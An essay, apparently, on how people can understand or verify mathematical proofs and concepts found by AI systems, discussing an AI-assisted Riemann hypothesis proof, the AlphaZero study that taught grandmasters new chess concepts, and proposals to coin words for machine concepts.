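Length and missing concepts are hard to separate. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length once it can use a shared library of definitions. Suppose a 1,000-line argument occurs 50 times in a proof. Writing it out each time takes 50,000 lines. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time reduces the total to 1,050. An AI system that fails to introduce such definitions makes its proof longer and hides the pattern from readers. Some of the missing explanation may therefore consist of concepts that nobody has named yet. The compact edition's success is consistent with this, though Sernau's team may also have found shorter routes to the same results.

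One step in the proof of the limit is unfamiliar in another way, because it uses a chain of about √*x* theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. When *x* is 10¹⁶, the chain has about 100 million of them. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested this length, and he expected it to astonish other mathematicians. Mathematicians already have the concept of a theta lift and can reason about a long chain without working through every link. If the early readings are right, they just hadn't thought of using the concept in this way.

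### Is a correct proof enough?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue for a new ideal of proof that includes human understanding. For most of history, they say, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true, and mathematicians could share those ideas and build on them. A proof also lets a mathematician check the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

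Their point about trust is the weaker one. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checks, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the result. They do have to trust the checking software, but mathematicians already rely on one another's work in much the same way. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reported that when the company Axiom Math translated it into Lean in late 2026, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But the mathematicians who wrote those papers understood their own parts of the classification, while Alpöge did not understand large parts of his proof when he released it.

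In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports that mathematicians commonly feel that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal of human understanding. He argues that if machines can produce proofs without understanding, universities should give academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, as they have for proofs of open problems.

The number theorist Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author, Alpöge, did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that name, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. A proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now an author can produce one without understanding it. Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book in a vast library, which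 everyone can now try to read.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same problem without AI. In this opposite case, experts could read the draft but could not be sure it was right. Within about eight hours, several people reported finding problems with the help of AI models. Persiflage already doubted the draft but did not take these reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

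How much people need to understand the proof depends on what they want from it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the certificate is enough to remove that assumption even if nobody understands the proof. But mathematicians who want to adapt the method to other problems need its ideas. So far they have only some of them, though they can look for the rest because the proof was released.

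### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn unfamiliar ideas from a machine. AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, but in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search had produced a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's representations such that, at every step,

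*v* · (representation in the chosen line) ≥ *v* · (representation in a rejected line)

Such a direction might represent something that the chosen plan was meant to increase. For plans that seemed meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also made *v* use as few of the network's numbers as possible, to leave out irrelevant information.

Many of these directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To check whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and again from the same number of positions from AlphaZero's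 games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, using its network's representations of both. It can show that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of people's, but it cannot rule out that a player has already thought of it.

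Four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took part in the study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

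| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence that they had learned the concepts is weak. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and there was no control group to rule this out because all the grandmasters received the same kind of teaching. They may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style of play without learning any particular concept. The researchers tested for this with the student network, which learned less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate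 a concept. A similar test for people would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's moves from positions unrelated to the concept.

The grandmasters' comments are some evidence that they understood the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's line was to move a bishop forward, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreat the bishop. The advanced pawn left the enemy king weaker, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called the provocation "clever" and explained why it worked. This player found none of the four moves for this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

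Players did not learn another of AlphaZero's concepts, which was to prioritise gaining space on the board even when behind in material. One grandmaster found such a move before the lesson but rejected a similar one afterwards because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies.

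Bishops, space and sacrifices are all familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it gives weight to each, because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. As with the theta lifts, the unfamiliar part may be how the system uses a familiar concept.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because there were no words for what AlphaZero was doing. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining such words. They argue that a good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey precise information. They tried this by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. One let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

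These examples show that people can give a model a new word and use it to control the model. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiment doesn't test whether they could learn a concept that only the model had. A stronger test would be to give people a new word along with examples, then check whether they apply it to new cases as the model does. They should also do better than people who saw the same examples without the word.

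### When to translate, teach or only check

People can rely on a check alone when they need only the result and can state exactly what would make it correct. The Riemann hypothesis meets both conditions. A nurse's question about whether a patient can safely wait does not meet the second, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of "safely". Each check also covers only one result, so verifying one proof is no reason to accept the same system's next answer without checking it.

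Translation is worth the effort when a method uses concepts people already have and they need to build on the result, repair it or take responsibility for it. AI can help translate, as it did with Rubinstein's guide. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) also encourages mathematicians to use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it. But a readable translation may not match the original. In mathematics, people can guard against this by stating the main steps of the readable version in Lean and checking that each follows from the ones before. The map of the Riemann proof does this for the end of the argument. It assumes the limit on the sum over primes, and Lean confirms that the Riemann hypothesis follows. In most other fields, people have to rely on less certain tests, such as whether an explanation helps them predict what the system will do.

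Teaching makes sense when people must use an idea themselves and have no familiar way to express it. It takes a lot of work. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their candidates and then needed many hours of grandmasters' time. A new sign of disease might be worth teaching to radiologists who will look for it in thousands of scans. A rough translation or a second test would be more practical for a pattern they will see only once.
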